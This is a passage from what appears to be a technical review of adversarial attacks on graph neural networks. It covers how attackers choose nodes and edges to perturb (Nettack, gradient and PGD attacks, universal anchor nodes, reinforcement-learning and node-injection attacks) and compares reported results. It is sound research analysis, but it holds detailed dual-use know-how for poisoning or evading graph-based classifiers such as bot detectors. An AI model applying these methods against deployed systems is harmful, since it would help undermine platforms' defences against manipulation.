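|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 85.7 | 85.0 | 85.2 | 85.1 |
| Random | 79.1 | 81.3 | 72.8 | 66.1 |
| Degree | 73.2 | 74.3 | 62.2 | 53.7 |
| PageRank | 78.7 | 76.6 | 73.3 | 58.7 |
| RWCS | 78.1 | 80.7 | 71.5 | 78.8 |
| GC-RWCS | 70.4 | 82.1 | 55.4 | 78.9 |
| InfMax-Unif | 69.5 | 81.8 | 53.7 | 78.5 |
| InfMax-Norm | 67.5 | 81.8 | 52.5 | 78.1 |

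In the rerun, the three best rules of 2021 do worse than random choice on both models. The difference must lie mainly in which nodes the rules selected, because random and degree selection did about as much damage to the GCN in both studies and more to the GAT in 2024, which rules out a weaker perturbation. The 20-point gap between PageRank and RWCS on the GAT in the rerun is also suspicious, since the two scores are closely related and their results were within 2 points of each other in 2021. This suggests that the two studies implemented the random-walk rules differently, but neither paper shows whether they did. Of the rules both papers tested, only degree and betweenness clearly beat random choice on PubMed in both.

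Yang and colleagues did not run the random-walk rules on two larger graphs, Flickr and Reddit, citing problems of scale. Reddit has 232,965 nodes, so a full matrix of influences between them would have 54 billion entries. That size is an obstacle for the greedy rules, which depend on which nodes influence which targets. RWCS needs only the column sums, which an attacker can compute by multiplying a single vector by M, L times over.

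### If the attacker adds edges instead

The advice to pick well-connected nodes applies only to attacks on features. Hussain and colleagues studied an attacker who sees only the adjacency matrix, not features or labels, and poisons the graph by adding edges. For this attacker, the best nodes to attack are the least central ones.

The reason is how a GCN weights each node's neighbours. A bot with many friends can spread an edited profile to all of them, which makes up for its small share in each. A new edge has only two ends, so its effect depends on its share of each end's neighbourhood. With plain averaging, and counting the account itself, a new friend makes up 1/3 of the neighbourhood of an account that had one friend, and 1/100 for an account that had 98. Hussain and colleagues derive a corresponding result for the standard GCN, in which one node's influence on another falls with the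 square root of the product of their degrees. They confirmed this by adding edges between groups of nodes with different degrees. Accuracy fell most when both ends had few links. Edges between distant nodes also did more harm than edges between close ones, presumably because they connect communities with different labels.

Structack takes the nodes with the lowest centrality, divides them into two halves and pairs them so that the linked nodes are as dissimilar as possible. In the experiments, it added 5% as many edges as the graph already had, and a GCN was trained on the result with five data splits and five starting points each. On Cora, accuracy fell from 83.4% to between 78.4% and 79.0%, depending on the centrality and similarity measures used. Random edges reduced it to 80.6%, and Metattack, which also uses the features and some of the labels, to 76.8%. On Polblogs, a network of political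 blogs, several versions of Structack did slightly better than Metattack. Structack had almost no effect on Citeseer, where accuracy stayed above 71.3%, compared with 71.9% on the clean graph. The best attack with access to features and labels reduced it to 63.8%.

The budget is also much larger than 1% of the nodes. On the version of Cora that Hussain and colleagues used, a budget of 5% of the edges adds 253 links between 506 different nodes, a fifth of the graph. An attack of that size is easy to notice. Hussain and colleagues compared the distributions of degrees and local clustering before and after the attack, and on Cora most versions of Structack changed them detectably once the added links exceeded 0.75% of the edges.

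## How do attackers use gradients to choose nodes and edges?

Degree, PageRank and the random-walk rules rank nodes by the edges alone. An attacker who also has the features and some of the labels can train a surrogate model on the graph. The attacker then scores each change that the budget and other limits allow by how much it would harm the surrogate's predictions, and makes the change with the highest score. The attacker can compute these scores exactly, one change at a time, or use a gradient to estimate them all at once.

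### Nettack

Zügner and colleagues chose exact scores for Nettack in 2018. The attack tries to push the classification margin of one target below zero, and it works as follows:

1. Train a surrogate on the clean graph. The surrogate is a two-layer GCN without the nonlinear function between the layers, a model that later papers call SGC (simplified graph convolution).
2. List the candidate changes. Each must involve a node the attacker controls and pass the tests that keep degrees and word combinations plausible.
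3. Score each candidate by the target's margin after the change.
4. Make the edge flip or feature flip with the best score.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the budget is spent.

Without the nonlinear function, the class scores of all nodes are simply Â²XW, where Â is the adjacency matrix with the GCN's degree weights and W is a single matrix of learned weights. The score in step 3 is therefore

$$\mathcal{L}_s = \max_{c \ne y}\,[\hat{A}^2XW]_{v_0c} - [\hat{A}^2XW]_{v_0y}$$

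where v₀ is the target and y its original class. To score an edge flip, the attacker needs only the row of Â² that belongs to the target, and Zügner and colleagues derived a formula that updates each entry of that row in constant time. Nettack can therefore evaluate every whole flip without running the network again.

Feature flips are simpler still. If an attacker adds feature i to node u, the gap between a wrong class c and the original class changes by

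$$[\hat{A}^2]_{v_0u}\,(W_{ic} - W_{iy})$$

The first factor depends only on the node and measures how strongly it influences the target, much like the random-walk probabilities in the graph-only rules. The second depends only on the feature, so in a linear surrogate the best node to edit is the one with the most influence on the target, as long as its most useful feature can be changed.

Zügner and colleagues attacked 40 correctly classified targets in each of five data splits: the ten with the highest margins, the ten with the lowest, and 20 random ones. The budget was the target's degree plus two. They trained the victim model on the altered graph. In the indirect version, the attacker controlled five random neighbours of the target but not the target itself. The table gives the share of targets (%) that a GCN still classified correctly.

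| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer | Polblogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90 | 88 | 93 |
| Nettack, direct | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Gradient baseline, direct | 3 | 7 | 41 |
| Random edges to other classes, direct | 61 | 60 | 36 |
| Nettack through five neighbours | 67 | 62 | 86 |

When Nettack attacked through the target's neighbours, it did less damage than adding random edges to the target, most clearly on Polblogs. Access to the target's own edges therefore mattered more than a good search. The indirect attacker also needed to know about 75% of the graph, whereas a direct attack still did significant damage when the attacker saw only the 10% closest to the target.

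### Why a slope can pick the wrong edge

The fast gradient attack (FGA), which Chen and colleagues also introduced in 2018, treats each entry of the adjacency matrix as a continuous variable. It computes the derivative of the target's loss with respect to every entry in one pass, instead of evaluating whole flips. Adding an absent edge with a positive derivative should raise the loss, as should removing an existing edge with a negative one. *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes FGA as flipping the valid edge with the largest absolute gradient. FGA can then recompute the gradient and repeat. It works on any differentiable GNN, so the attacker doesn't have to use a linear surrogate.

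A derivative is the slope at an edge's current value, but an edge can only change from 0 to 1 or back. Suppose a GNN replaces each account's number with the plain average over the account and its friends. Account P has one friend, account Q has three, and all six accounts have the number 0. The attacker wants the larger increase and can link either P to a bot with the value 0.9 or Q to a bot with the value 1.6. If the new edge has weight w, P's average is 0.9w/(2 + w) and Q's is 1.6w/(4 + w).

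| Candidate edge | Slope at w = 0 | Actual effect at w = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| P to its bot | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Q to its bot | 0.40 | 0.32 |

The slope is larger for P, but adding the edge to Q has the larger effect. The slope at zero doesn't account for the new friend enlarging the group over which the GNN averages. If the group has d members, including the account itself, the slope overstates the effect of an added edge by a factor of (d + 1)/d, which is an overstatement of 50% for P, 25% for Q and 1% for an account with 99 friends. For removals, the slope understates the effect. In this simple model, ranking by slope therefore favours additions over removals and low-degree nodes over well-connected ones.

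The errors can be worse in real GNNs. When Zügner and colleagues plotted gradients against actual changes in the loss, some pairs differed in sign. The effect on attack success varied by graph. In *Graph Universal Adversarial Attacks*, Zang, Xie and colleagues (2020) gave FGA and Nettack the same number of changes per target. FGA did slightly better on Cora, where it changed 89.7% of predictions and Nettack changed 86.1%, but on Polblogs FGA changed only 57.7% and Nettack 76.9%. The gradient baseline in the Nettack paper also did much worse than Nettack on Polblogs.

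Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?*, proposed measuring the slope at several points along the flip and averaging:

$$g_{uv} \approx \lambda \sum_{s=1}^{1/\lambda} \left.\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_{uv}}\right|_{A_{uv} = s\lambda}$$

With λ = 1/2, this gives 0.24 for P and 0.29 for Q, so two samples are enough to rank the candidates correctly. As λ shrinks, the average approaches the exact change in the loss, which the attacker could also get by evaluating the graph with and without the edge. Sampling saves time because one gradient computation covers a whole batch of candidate edges. But Liu and colleagues still used ordinary slopes to choose the shortlist, so a good flip with a small initial slope never reached the second stage.

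They also found that the gradient depends on the surrogate's random starting weights. Across 500 retrainings on the same graph, one edge had an average gradient of about 0.007 and another about 0.004, and flipping the first did more damage. The two distributions overlapped, so a single surrogate could rank the edges in the wrong order. To address this, they carried over part of the gradient from earlier steps of the attack, which averages out some of the noise without training extra models.

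### Searching over many edges at once

Greedy attacks choose one flip at a time and can't undo an early mistake. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Kaidi Xu and colleagues adapted to graphs in 2019, adjusts all possible flips together. It gives each flip a probability between 0 and 1 and repeats two steps. First it moves every probability in the direction that raises the loss. Then it projects the probabilities back onto the allowed range, so that their sum is at most the budget Δ. This optimisation runs on a graph with fractional edges, but the attack needs whole ones, so at the end the attacker draws flips at random according to the probabilities and keeps a draw that fits the budget.

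PGD needs a number for every pair of nodes. PubMed has about 194 million pairs, and Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, put the memory for such an attack at around 20 GB. They reduced it with projected randomized block coordinate descent (PR-BCD), which optimises only a random sample, or block, of the possible flips at a time:

1. Draw a block of node pairs at random and set their flip probabilities to zero.
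2. Take one gradient step and one projection, as in PGD, for the pairs in the block.
3. Keep the most promising pairs and replace at least half of the block with new random ones.
4. After a set number of rounds, stop replacing pairs, fine-tune the probabilities that remain and draw the final flips.

The extra memory depends on the size of the block instead of the square of the number of nodes. Geisler and colleagues used PR-BCD to attack all nodes together in a graph of 2.5 million nodes. They also attacked single nodes in a graph of 111 million, with a GNN built for very large graphs. On small graphs, PR-BCD did about as well as PGD over a wide range of block sizes, but block size mattered more on larger graphs. These were white-box evasion attacks in which the attacker knew the graph, the labels and the model.

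SGA, by Li and colleagues, saves memory when attacking a single target by computing gradients only on a small subgraph around it, with SGC as the surrogate. This doesn't miss any useful existing edges, because in a two-layer model an edge beyond the target's two-hop neighbourhood has no effect on its scores. The best node to link to the target may lie outside the subgraph, though. Still, when Ngo and colleagues reran these attacks with one flip per target against a GCN on Cora, the misclassification rate after evasion ranged only from 26.3% for SGA to 32.1% for PR-BCD.

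### How the loss wastes the budget

In an untargeted attack, every node contributes to the gradient, and the loss determines how much. Most early attacks maximised cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability P that the model gives to the right class. As with RWCS, an attack can raise this loss by making existing errors worse. Geisler and colleagues often saw the loss rise on large graphs while accuracy stayed the same. When they attacked PubMed using cross-entropy and a budget of 1% of the edges, much of the budget went to nodes that the model already misclassified.

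Geisler and colleagues argue that a good loss should ignore misclassified nodes and favour correctly classified ones close to the decision boundary, which are the easiest to flip. The Carlini-Wagner loss, a margin-based loss common in attacks on image classifiers, stops increasing once a node crosses the boundary but gives no preference to nodes near it. In the worst case, the attack uses its whole budget on confidently classified nodes and flips none of them. Cross-entropy restricted to correctly classified nodes made a greedy attack more than three times as strong, but it hardly helped PGD. One likely reason is that a node stops contributing to the gradient once it is misclassified, so the next projection may shrink the edge changes that caused the error and make the node correct again. For PGD and PR-BCD, Geisler and colleagues therefore apply the hyperbolic tangent to the negative margin.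 This loss keeps increasing a little past the boundary, then levels off.

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reasonable Budget Allocation in Untargeted Graph Structure Attacks via Gradient Debias*, described the same problem as a bias in the gradient. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial(-\ln P)}{\partial A} = -\frac{1}{P}\,\frac{\partial P}{\partial A}$$

so cross-entropy multiplies each node's contribution by 1/P. The factor is 10 for a node with a confidence of 0.1 and 2.5 for one with 0.4. In their example, removing one edge lowers one node's confidence from 0.7 to 0.2 and leaves a neighbour at 0.6. With two classes, the first node is already wrong and the attacker should move on to the neighbour, but the gradient keeps pointing to the first node. Each further change lowers its confidence and makes its gradient larger still.

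Their attack, GraD, cancels the factor by minimising P itself. They say that this makes all nodes equally important to the attacker, but P comes out of a softmax, which adds weights of its own. The rate at which each objective changes with the score of the right class is 1 − P for cross-entropy and P(1 − P) for GraD:

| Confidence in the right class | Weight under cross-entropy | Weight under GraD |
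|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 |

GraD therefore gives the most weight to nodes with middling confidence, which are often near the decision boundary, and little to nodes the model already clearly misclassifies. Liu and colleagues also measured the largest gradients at middling confidence.

They tested GraD as a gray-box poisoning attack with a budget of 5% of the edges, a linear GCN as the surrogate and a different GCN as the victim. The table gives the victim's accuracy (%) over ten runs. The version of Metattack in the table uses predicted labels for unlabelled nodes.

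| Attack | Cora | Cora-ML | Citeseer | Polblogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 81.7 | 84.0 | 69.9 | 95.4 |
| Random edges | 81.2 | 82.8 | 67.8 | 84.0 |
| Metattack | 75.8 | 76.2 | 60.4 | 75.8 |
| GraD | 71.4 | 75.0 | 55.8 | 69.5 |

Node confidence after the attacks supports this explanation. Metattack left many nodes with very high confidence and many with very low confidence, as expected if it repeatedly targeted the same nodes. GraD left fewer nodes at both extremes.

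This work is about low confidence, not low degree. The preference for low-degree nodes is partly justified, because they are easier to fool. After direct Nettack attacks, a GCN still correctly classified 5% of targets with more than 100 links, but only 0.3% of those with one to five. Fang and colleagues prove a version of this for a one-layer GCN in which every added edge carries the same amount of harmful information. Low-degree nodes are also more harmful to link to, as in the experiments of Hussain and colleagues. An untargeted attack that counts all errors equally should therefore use much of its budget on low-degree nodes. The mistake is the extra preference that comes from the slope, as in the example of P and Q.

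### Choosing the best node near a target

In all of these attacks, the perturbed nodes are simply the ends of whichever edges score best, or the owners of the best feature changes. Other methods choose the node first. PoisonProbe, from Takahashi (2020), in *Indirect Adversarial Attacks via Poisoning Neighbors for Graph Convolutional Networks*, edits the features of a single node two or more hops from the target. To rank the nodes at two hops, it computes

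$$\phi(v) = \sum_{\eta} \frac{1}{|\mathcal{N}_\eta|}$$

where the sum runs over the nodes η that connect v to the target, and |𝒩_η| is the number of neighbours of η. A bot that reaches the target through a friend with two links scores 1/2, and through a friend with 100 links it scores 1/100. Several shared friends add up. Apart from links to self, this is the probability that a two-step random walk from the target ends at v, multiplied by the target's degree, which is the same for every candidate. PoisonProbe therefore applies the idea behind RWCS to one target at a time.

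The attacker uses the model's gradients only after choosing the node, to find the smallest feature change that makes the model give the target a chosen wrong label. Despite its name, the attack is white-box evasion, because the GCN is already trained and stays fixed.

Takahashi ran 200 attacks per setting on a two-layer GCN. On Cora-ML, the top-ranked node at two hops succeeded in 99.0% of attacks, a random one in 92% and the bottom-ranked one in 89.5%. On Citeseer, the top-ranked and random nodes always succeeded, and the bottom-ranked one succeeded in 97.0% of attacks. The ranking affected the size of the feature change much more than the success rate. The average change with the top-ranked node was about a ninth of that with the bottom-ranked node on Cora-ML, and about an eighteenth on Citeseer. On Cora-ML, using the top-ranked node also changed the labels of fewer other nodes, 12 on average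 compared with 23 for the bottom-ranked one.

The choice of node matters mainly when the attacker must keep the changes small enough to go unnoticed. In *Single-Node Attacks for Fooling Graph Neural Networks*, Finkelshtein and colleagues studied the extreme case, where the attacker controls a single node and cannot choose which one. They found that changing that node's features or edges could still mislead a GNN about another node, and that the attack became stronger when the attacker could choose the node.

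### A few nodes that work against any target

Zang and colleagues looked for a small set of "anchor nodes" that an attacker could use against every target. To attack a target, the attacker flips its link to each anchor, adding the link if it is absent and removing it if it is present. Their algorithm, Graph Universal Attack (GUA), gives every node in the graph a number between 0 and 1 and goes through the training nodes one by one. If the current numbers don't fool the GCN on a training node, GUA uses gradients to find the smallest adjustment that does, and adds it to the numbers. A limit on the overall size of the numbers keeps the set small. After each pass, the nodes with numbers above 0.5 become the anchors. The search ends when the anchors fool the GCN on 90% of the training nodes, or after 100 passes.

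The search is white-box because it needs the gradients of a trained GCN. It found an average of 7.9 anchors on Cora, 7.7 on Citeseer and 26.6 on Polblogs. The table shows the percentage of test nodes whose predicted label changed, for GUA and for simpler ways of choosing about the same number of anchors.

| Choice of anchors | Cora | Citeseer | Polblogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random nodes | 22.0 | 26.6 | 17.6 |
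| Random nodes from the best-connected 10% | 26.7 | 51.7 | 17.3 |
| Random nodes from a single class | 62.6 | 54.5 | 32.5 |
| Most confidently classified nodes of a single class | 79.6 | 73.5 | 36.1 |
| GUA | 84.2 | 77.1 | 43.1 |

Most of the gain over random choice comes from taking all anchors from one class, which GUA nearly always did without being instructed to. Nodes in Cora have few neighbours, so eight new ones with the same label easily outweigh them. On Cora, 99.9% of the successful attacks moved the target into the anchors' class, and attacks on nodes already in that class never succeeded. On the two citation graphs, an attacker who picked the most confidently classified members of one class came within five points of the full algorithm. Adding more random anchors didn't help, and even a thousand changed fewer than 40% of the labels on Cora.

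Anchors found on the GCN also worked against other models without further optimisation. On Cora, they changed 85.2% of predictions for a GAT, 85.8% for DeepWalk and 80.8% for node2vec, the last two being classifiers based on node embeddings. On Polblogs, the success rate fell from 43.1% on the GCN to between 33.2% and 41.6% on the other three. Zang and colleagues say the anchors transfer because all of these models rely on the target's neighbourhood, which the attack changes.

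### Choosing nodes and features together

The graph-only rules, including InfMax, apply the same feature change to every node they select. GAIM, an evasion attack from Yang and colleagues, designs the change for each node and uses the result to choose which nodes to attack. The attacker trains an SGC surrogate on the graph's features and labels, without querying the victim model. Yang and colleagues call this setting black-box, but it is gray-box in Jin and colleagues' scheme.

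For each candidate node i below the degree cap and each node j within its reach, GAIM looks for the feature change at i that does most to move j from its predicted class ĉ to another class c. In a linear surrogate, each feature d contributes separately, at a rate of

$$\omega_d = \alpha_{ij}\,(W_{dc} - W_{d\hat{c}})$$

where α_ij is the weight with which i's features reach j. The best change therefore pushes each feature to its upper limit if ω_d is positive and to its lower limit if it is negative, keeping only the features that contribute most. If this is enough to flip j, then j counts towards i's score for class c. The node's final score is the largest number of nodes it can push into any one class. If a bot could make five accounts look genuine and push three others into a different class, it would score five.

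Yang and colleagues count only one class because changes that push neighbours in different directions can cancel out when the attacker merges them. Once GAIM has counted a node for one candidate, it doesn't count that node again for another, much like the greedy correction in GC-RWCS. The final change to the selected node's features consists of the edits that appear most often in the solutions for its neighbours.

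Yang and colleagues tested GAIM in the same rerun as the graph-only rules, and lowered the budget from 1% to 0.1% of nodes on the two larger graphs, Flickr and Reddit. The table shows a GCN's accuracy (%).

| Dataset | No attack | Random nodes | Best graph-only rule | GAIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 86.3 | 82.6 | 80.0 (degree) | 67.6 |
| Citeseer | 74.9 | 70.9 | 64.9 (InfMax-Norm) | 57.1 |
| PubMed | 85.0 | 81.3 | 74.3 (degree) | 61.1 |
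| Flickr | 51.9 | 48.0 | 46.1 (betweenness) | 44.5 |
| Reddit | 94.1 | 93.8 | 92.4 (PageRank) | 73.1 |

Reddit's features have no natural limits, so Yang and colleagues let each one move to the highest or lowest value anywhere in the data, which partly explains the large effect there. GAIM also had the strongest effect on the other two victim models, a JK-Net and a GAT, except against the GAT on Cora, where InfMax-Unif lowered accuracy to 52.7% and GAIM only to 61.2%.

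GAIM beats the graph-only rules mostly because it tailors the feature change to each node. When Yang and colleagues gave all selected nodes the same feature change, the GCN's accuracy on Cora was 77.7%, compared with 67.4% under full GAIM in the same test. With a shared change, GAIM's choice of nodes was only about two points better than choosing by degree. Across models and citation graphs, sharing the change weakened the attack by 7.4 points on average, and letting the wrong labels differ weakened it by 4.1.

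### Choosing nodes by their role in small subgraphs

GOttack (Alom, Ngo and colleagues, 2025) returns to graph structure but uses finer detail than degree. It groups nodes by their positions in small connected subgraphs. Interchangeable positions form an orbit, so a chain of three nodes has two orbits, one for the ends and one for the middle. Counting how often a node occupies each orbit gives a profile of its surroundings, and two nodes with the same degree can have quite different profiles.

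Ngo and colleagues describe GOttack as a gradient-based attack that targets groups of structurally equivalent nodes and exploits their influence. The grouping leaves the attacker fewer candidates to score than in Nettack, which scores every allowed flip. In the 2026 rerun on Cora, with a GCN as the victim and one flip per target, GOttack's misclassification rate was 28.5% for evasion and 33.3% for poisoning, almost the same as Nettack's 29.6% and 33.5%.

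## Can the choice of nodes be learned?

Nettack and most other gradient-based attacks start a new search for every target and need a model whose parameters or gradients the attacker can use. An attacker who can only query the victim model can still try changes, see how they affect the predictions, and learn from the results. This is the setting of reinforcement learning, in which a program uses trial and error to learn a policy, a rule for choosing actions that lead to a reward. A trained policy can choose nodes for targets it was not trained on, so the same training can serve many attacks.

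### The attack as a series of decisions

Dai, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*, set out the formulation that most later attacks adapt. Their attack, RL-S2V, treats edge changes as a Markov decision process, a series of choices in which the next situation depends only on the present one and the action taken. It has four parts:

- The state is the graph as changed so far, together with the target node.
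- An action adds or removes one edge, so it amounts to choosing a pair of nodes.
- The reward is 1 if the victim model misclassifies the target at the end and −1 if it does not. Earlier steps earn nothing.
- The episode ends after a fixed number of changes, which is the budget.

With a budget of three edges, the attacker learns only after the third whether the sequence worked, and not which edges helped. Several later attacks therefore reward each step by how much it increases the victim's loss on the target. These increases add up to the total rise in the loss over an episode, so the aim is much the same, but the attacker gets feedback at every step. To compute this reward, the attacker needs the victim's class probabilities, whereas RL-S2V needs only the predicted label. A higher loss does not always change the prediction, so some attacks add a bonus when the label flips.

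### Choosing a pair in two steps

A graph with N nodes has about N² ordered pairs, too many to score at every step. RL-S2V picks one end of the edge and then the other, so it scores N options twice. On Cora this reduces about 7.3 million options to 5,416. Dai and colleagues also attacked a graph of financial transactions with 2.4 million nodes, where it reduces 5.7 trillion options to 4.8 million.

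The two steps lead to the same best pair as a full search if the score of the first node u already takes the best partner v into account:

$$Q^{1}(s,u) = \max_{v}\, Q^{2}(s,u,v)$$

Here s is the state, and the two functions Q estimate the reward the attacker can still obtain. Suppose bot A would gain 0.9 by befriending one particular account and 0.1 by befriending any other, while bot B would gain 0.4 with every account. The first step should pick A, although A gains less than B with almost every account. A neural network has to estimate that 0.9 without trying the accounts one by one. If it underestimates A and the first step picks B, the second step cannot correct the mistake, because A is no longer available.

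### Two ways to learn

Q-learning trains a network to predict Q(s, a), the total reward from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. The attacker then takes the action with the highest prediction. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_Q = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat{Q}(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right)^2\right]$$

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state and γ is a discount of at most 1 on later rewards. Q̂ is an older copy of the network, which keeps the training goal from shifting at every update. The loss is zero when each prediction equals the immediate reward plus the best prediction for the next state.

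A policy gradient method skips these predictions and directly adjusts π(a|s), the probability of taking action a in state s. In the version called actor-critic, the loss for one action is

$$\mathcal{L}_\pi = -\ln \pi(a \mid s)\,\bigl(R - V(s)\bigr)$$

where R is the reward that followed and V(s) is a second network's forecast of it. If the forecast was 0.4 and the attack earned 1, the difference is +0.6 and training makes the action more likely. If the attack earned 0, the difference is −0.4 and the action becomes less likely. REINFORCE, an older method, uses R without the forecast. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) limits how far one update can move the probabilities.

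Dai and colleagues found Q-learning more stable than actor-critic in preliminary tests. Attacks that also design a new node's features tend to use policy gradients, because there are too many possible feature vectors to predict a value for each.

### Learning which edges to change

RL-S2V computes its scores with a small GNN called structure2vec. According to the survey *Graph Reinforcement Learning for Combinatorial Optimization* (2024), RL-S2V is a variant of an algorithm that Khalil and colleagues published in 2017.

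For node classification, Dai and colleagues attacked a trained GCN and let the attacker delete one edge within two hops of the target. They trained the policy on 1,000 targets, using queries to the GCN, then applied it without queries to 500 other targets in the same graph. An exhaustive search over all permitted deletions gives the upper limit for any attack. The table gives the GCN's accuracy (%).

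| Method | Cora, queried | Cora, new | Citeseer, queried | Citeseer, new | PubMed, queried | PubMed, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 81.0 | 80.2 | 71.6 | 72.6 | 79.9 | 80.4 |
| Random deletion | 78.5 | 78.4 | 67.6 | 68.0 | 79.0 | 79.0 |
| Largest gradient | 71.3 | – | 63.0 | – | 72.4 | – |
| RL-S2V | 71.2 | 75.0 | 62.7 | 66.0 | 72.8 | 74.0 |
| Exhaustive search | 70.7 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 62.6 | 71.8 | 71.0 |

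On the queried targets, RL-S2V achieved 88% to 98% of the possible reduction in accuracy. This is weak evidence of learning, because an attacker who can query the victim about a target could try every deletion, as the exhaustive search did. New targets, for which RL-S2V could not query the victim, are a better test. On these it achieved 55% to 68% of the possible reduction, compared with 15% to 46% for random deletion. The policy therefore learned something general about which edges matter, but it was less effective without queries.

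The only simple rule in this comparison is random choice. An attacker without queries could, for example, delete the edge to the neighbour with the fewest links, and the experiment does not show whether RL-S2V would beat that rule. The experiment also makes little use of the two-step search, because the attacker chooses only among existing edges near one target, and the search matters most when the attacker can add edges anywhere.

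Dai and colleagues also tested the policy on new graphs. The victim classified each graph by its number of connected components. On 150 random graphs with 40 to 50 nodes, RL-S2V lowered the deepest victim's accuracy from 98.7% to 44.7%, while random changes lowered it to 87.3%. On graphs with 15 to 20 nodes, a victim of the same depth kept 92.0% accuracy under attack. All the graphs came from the same random generator, so this is evidence of transfer only between similar graphs.

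### Rewiring in place of adding and deleting

*Attacking Graph Convolutional Networks via Rewiring* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2019) presents ReWatt, which changes the attacker's action to rewiring. The attacker picks three nodes, removes the edge between the first and the second, and links the first to the third, which must be two hops from the first. The numbers of nodes and edges stay the same. In a social network, this would look like a user dropping one friend and adding a friend of a friend.

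The policy first picks an existing edge, then the end of it that will keep a link, then that node's new neighbour. It is trained by policy gradient and needs only the victim's predicted label. The reward is 1 when the prediction flips and −1/K for every step that doesn't flip it, where K is the number of rewirings allowed. This favours finishing early.

ReWatt attacks graph classification, so it has no target node, and its results are weak evidence about choosing bots near a particular account. On held-out graphs from a collection of online discussions, one rewiring changed 14.4% of a GCN's predictions. RL-S2V changed 9.5% with an equivalent budget of two edge changes. On a smaller collection, the rates were 9.0% and 4.5%, but the test set had only about 100 graphs, so the gap is four or five graphs. With two or three rewirings on that collection, the two attacks tied.

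Comparing ReWatt with random rewiring is a cleaner test of learned choice, because both make the same type of change. With a budget of 3% of the edges, ReWatt changed 38.7% of predictions on the first collection and random rewiring changed 21.6%. ReWatt's success rate rose to 42.8% when the third node could be anywhere in the graph, so the two-hop rule, which is meant to hide the attack, also weakens it somewhat. These comparisons included no rule based on degree or centrality.

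### Searching around the policy's choice

Some graphs contain several types of node, such as papers, authors and research fields. Gao and Xiao (2024), in *Top K Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Attacks on Heterogeneous Graph Node Classification*, use these types to divide up the search. To attack a paper node, their policy first chooses a type, such as "author", then a node of that type, and adds or removes the link between the two nodes. They train the policy with REINFORCE, using the victim's loss as the reward, or 10 if the prediction flips.

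During an attack, the attacker looks up the nodes most similar to the trained policy's choice, tries each on the victim and keeps one that flips the prediction. If none does, the attacker keeps the one that changes the output most. The table shows how one edge change affects the accuracy (%) of HAN, an attention-based GNN for graphs with several node types, on two academic graphs (ACM and DBLP) and a film graph (IMDB).

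| Choice of node | ACM | IMDB | DBLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96 | 73 | 85 |
| Random, edge added | 90 | 71 | 83 |
| Random, edge removed | 93 | 69 | 83 |
| Betweenness, edge added | 94 | 71 | 85 |
| Betweenness, edge removed | 95 | 72 | 85 |
| Policy alone | 56 | 43 | 51 |
| Policy and similar nodes | 33 | 17 | 49 |

This attack changes no features, so its whole effect comes from the choice of edges. The policy alone does far better than both simple rules, but its lead can shrink with a larger budget. With five changes on ACM, for example, random removal lowered accuracy to 39% and the policy alone lowered it to 32%.

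The gain from the last step is harder to interpret. The step replaces one choice with many trials, although Gao and Xiao describe it as a way to reduce the number of options. They set the number of candidates at 0.5% of the nodes of each type, which is about 87 of the 17,351 authors in ACM. The attacker can therefore make dozens of queries per edge that the version without this step does not make. A fair control would try 87 random authors on the victim and keep the best. Without that control, we cannot tell how much of the gain comes from looking near the policy's choice and how much from the extra queries. HAN is the only victim, and the policy networks are also built on HAN.

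### Where should a new node attach itself?

An attacker who injects new nodes instead of editing existing ones must still choose which existing nodes to link them to. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Node Injection Attacks on Graphs via Reinforcement Learning*, applied Q-learning to this choice. Their attack, NIPA, poisons the graph before training and makes three decisions at each step: which new node to use, which node to link it to, and which label to give the new node. With 281 new nodes in Cora-ML, making these decisions separately reduces the number of options from about 6.1 million combinations to 3,379 in total.

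In NIPA, the attacker trains a simulated classifier on the poisoned graph instead of querying the victim, and receives a reward of 1 for each step that lowers the classifier's accuracy on a validation set and −1 for any other step. The attacker therefore needs labels, and must also get false labels into the victim's training data. A platform that trains only on accounts its moderators have checked would keep those false labels out.

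Every attack in the comparison sets the new nodes' features to the average of the real features plus random noise, rather than learning them, so the attacks differ only in their edges and labels. One version of NIPA assigns labels at random, as the other attacks do, so it differs from them only in its choice of edges. The table gives a GCN's accuracy (%) when the attacker increases the number of nodes by 1% or 10%.

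| Attack | Cora-ML, 1% | Cora-ML, 10% | Citeseer, 1% | Citeseer, 10% | PubMed, 1% | PubMed, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 85.4 | 85.4 | 77.3 | 77.3 | 85.6 | 85.6 |
| Random edges | 84.0 | 75.6 | 75.8 | 71.5 | 84.9 | 77.0 |
| Edges to well-connected nodes | 82.7 | 77.4 | 75.8 | 68.1 | 84.9 | 76.2 |
| NIPA, random labels | 80.4 | 72.1 | 71.9 | 63.0 | 84.1 | 70.4 |
| NIPA | 79.0 | 69.8 | 70.1 | 62.0 | 82.4 | 69.0 |

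With 10% new nodes, learned edges lowered accuracy by 3.6 to 5.8 points more than the better of the two simple rules, and learned labels added another 1.0 to 2.3 points. Of the injection studies, this one most directly measures the value of learning which nodes to choose. The evidence is solid on Citeseer but weaker elsewhere. For the version with random labels, the standard deviation over five data splits was 3.8 points on Cora-ML and 8.1 on PubMed.

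The comparison also omits a simple rule that attaches new nodes to the least connected accounts. Given what Hussain and colleagues found about added edges, this is the simple rule most likely to do well, and it might close much of the gap.

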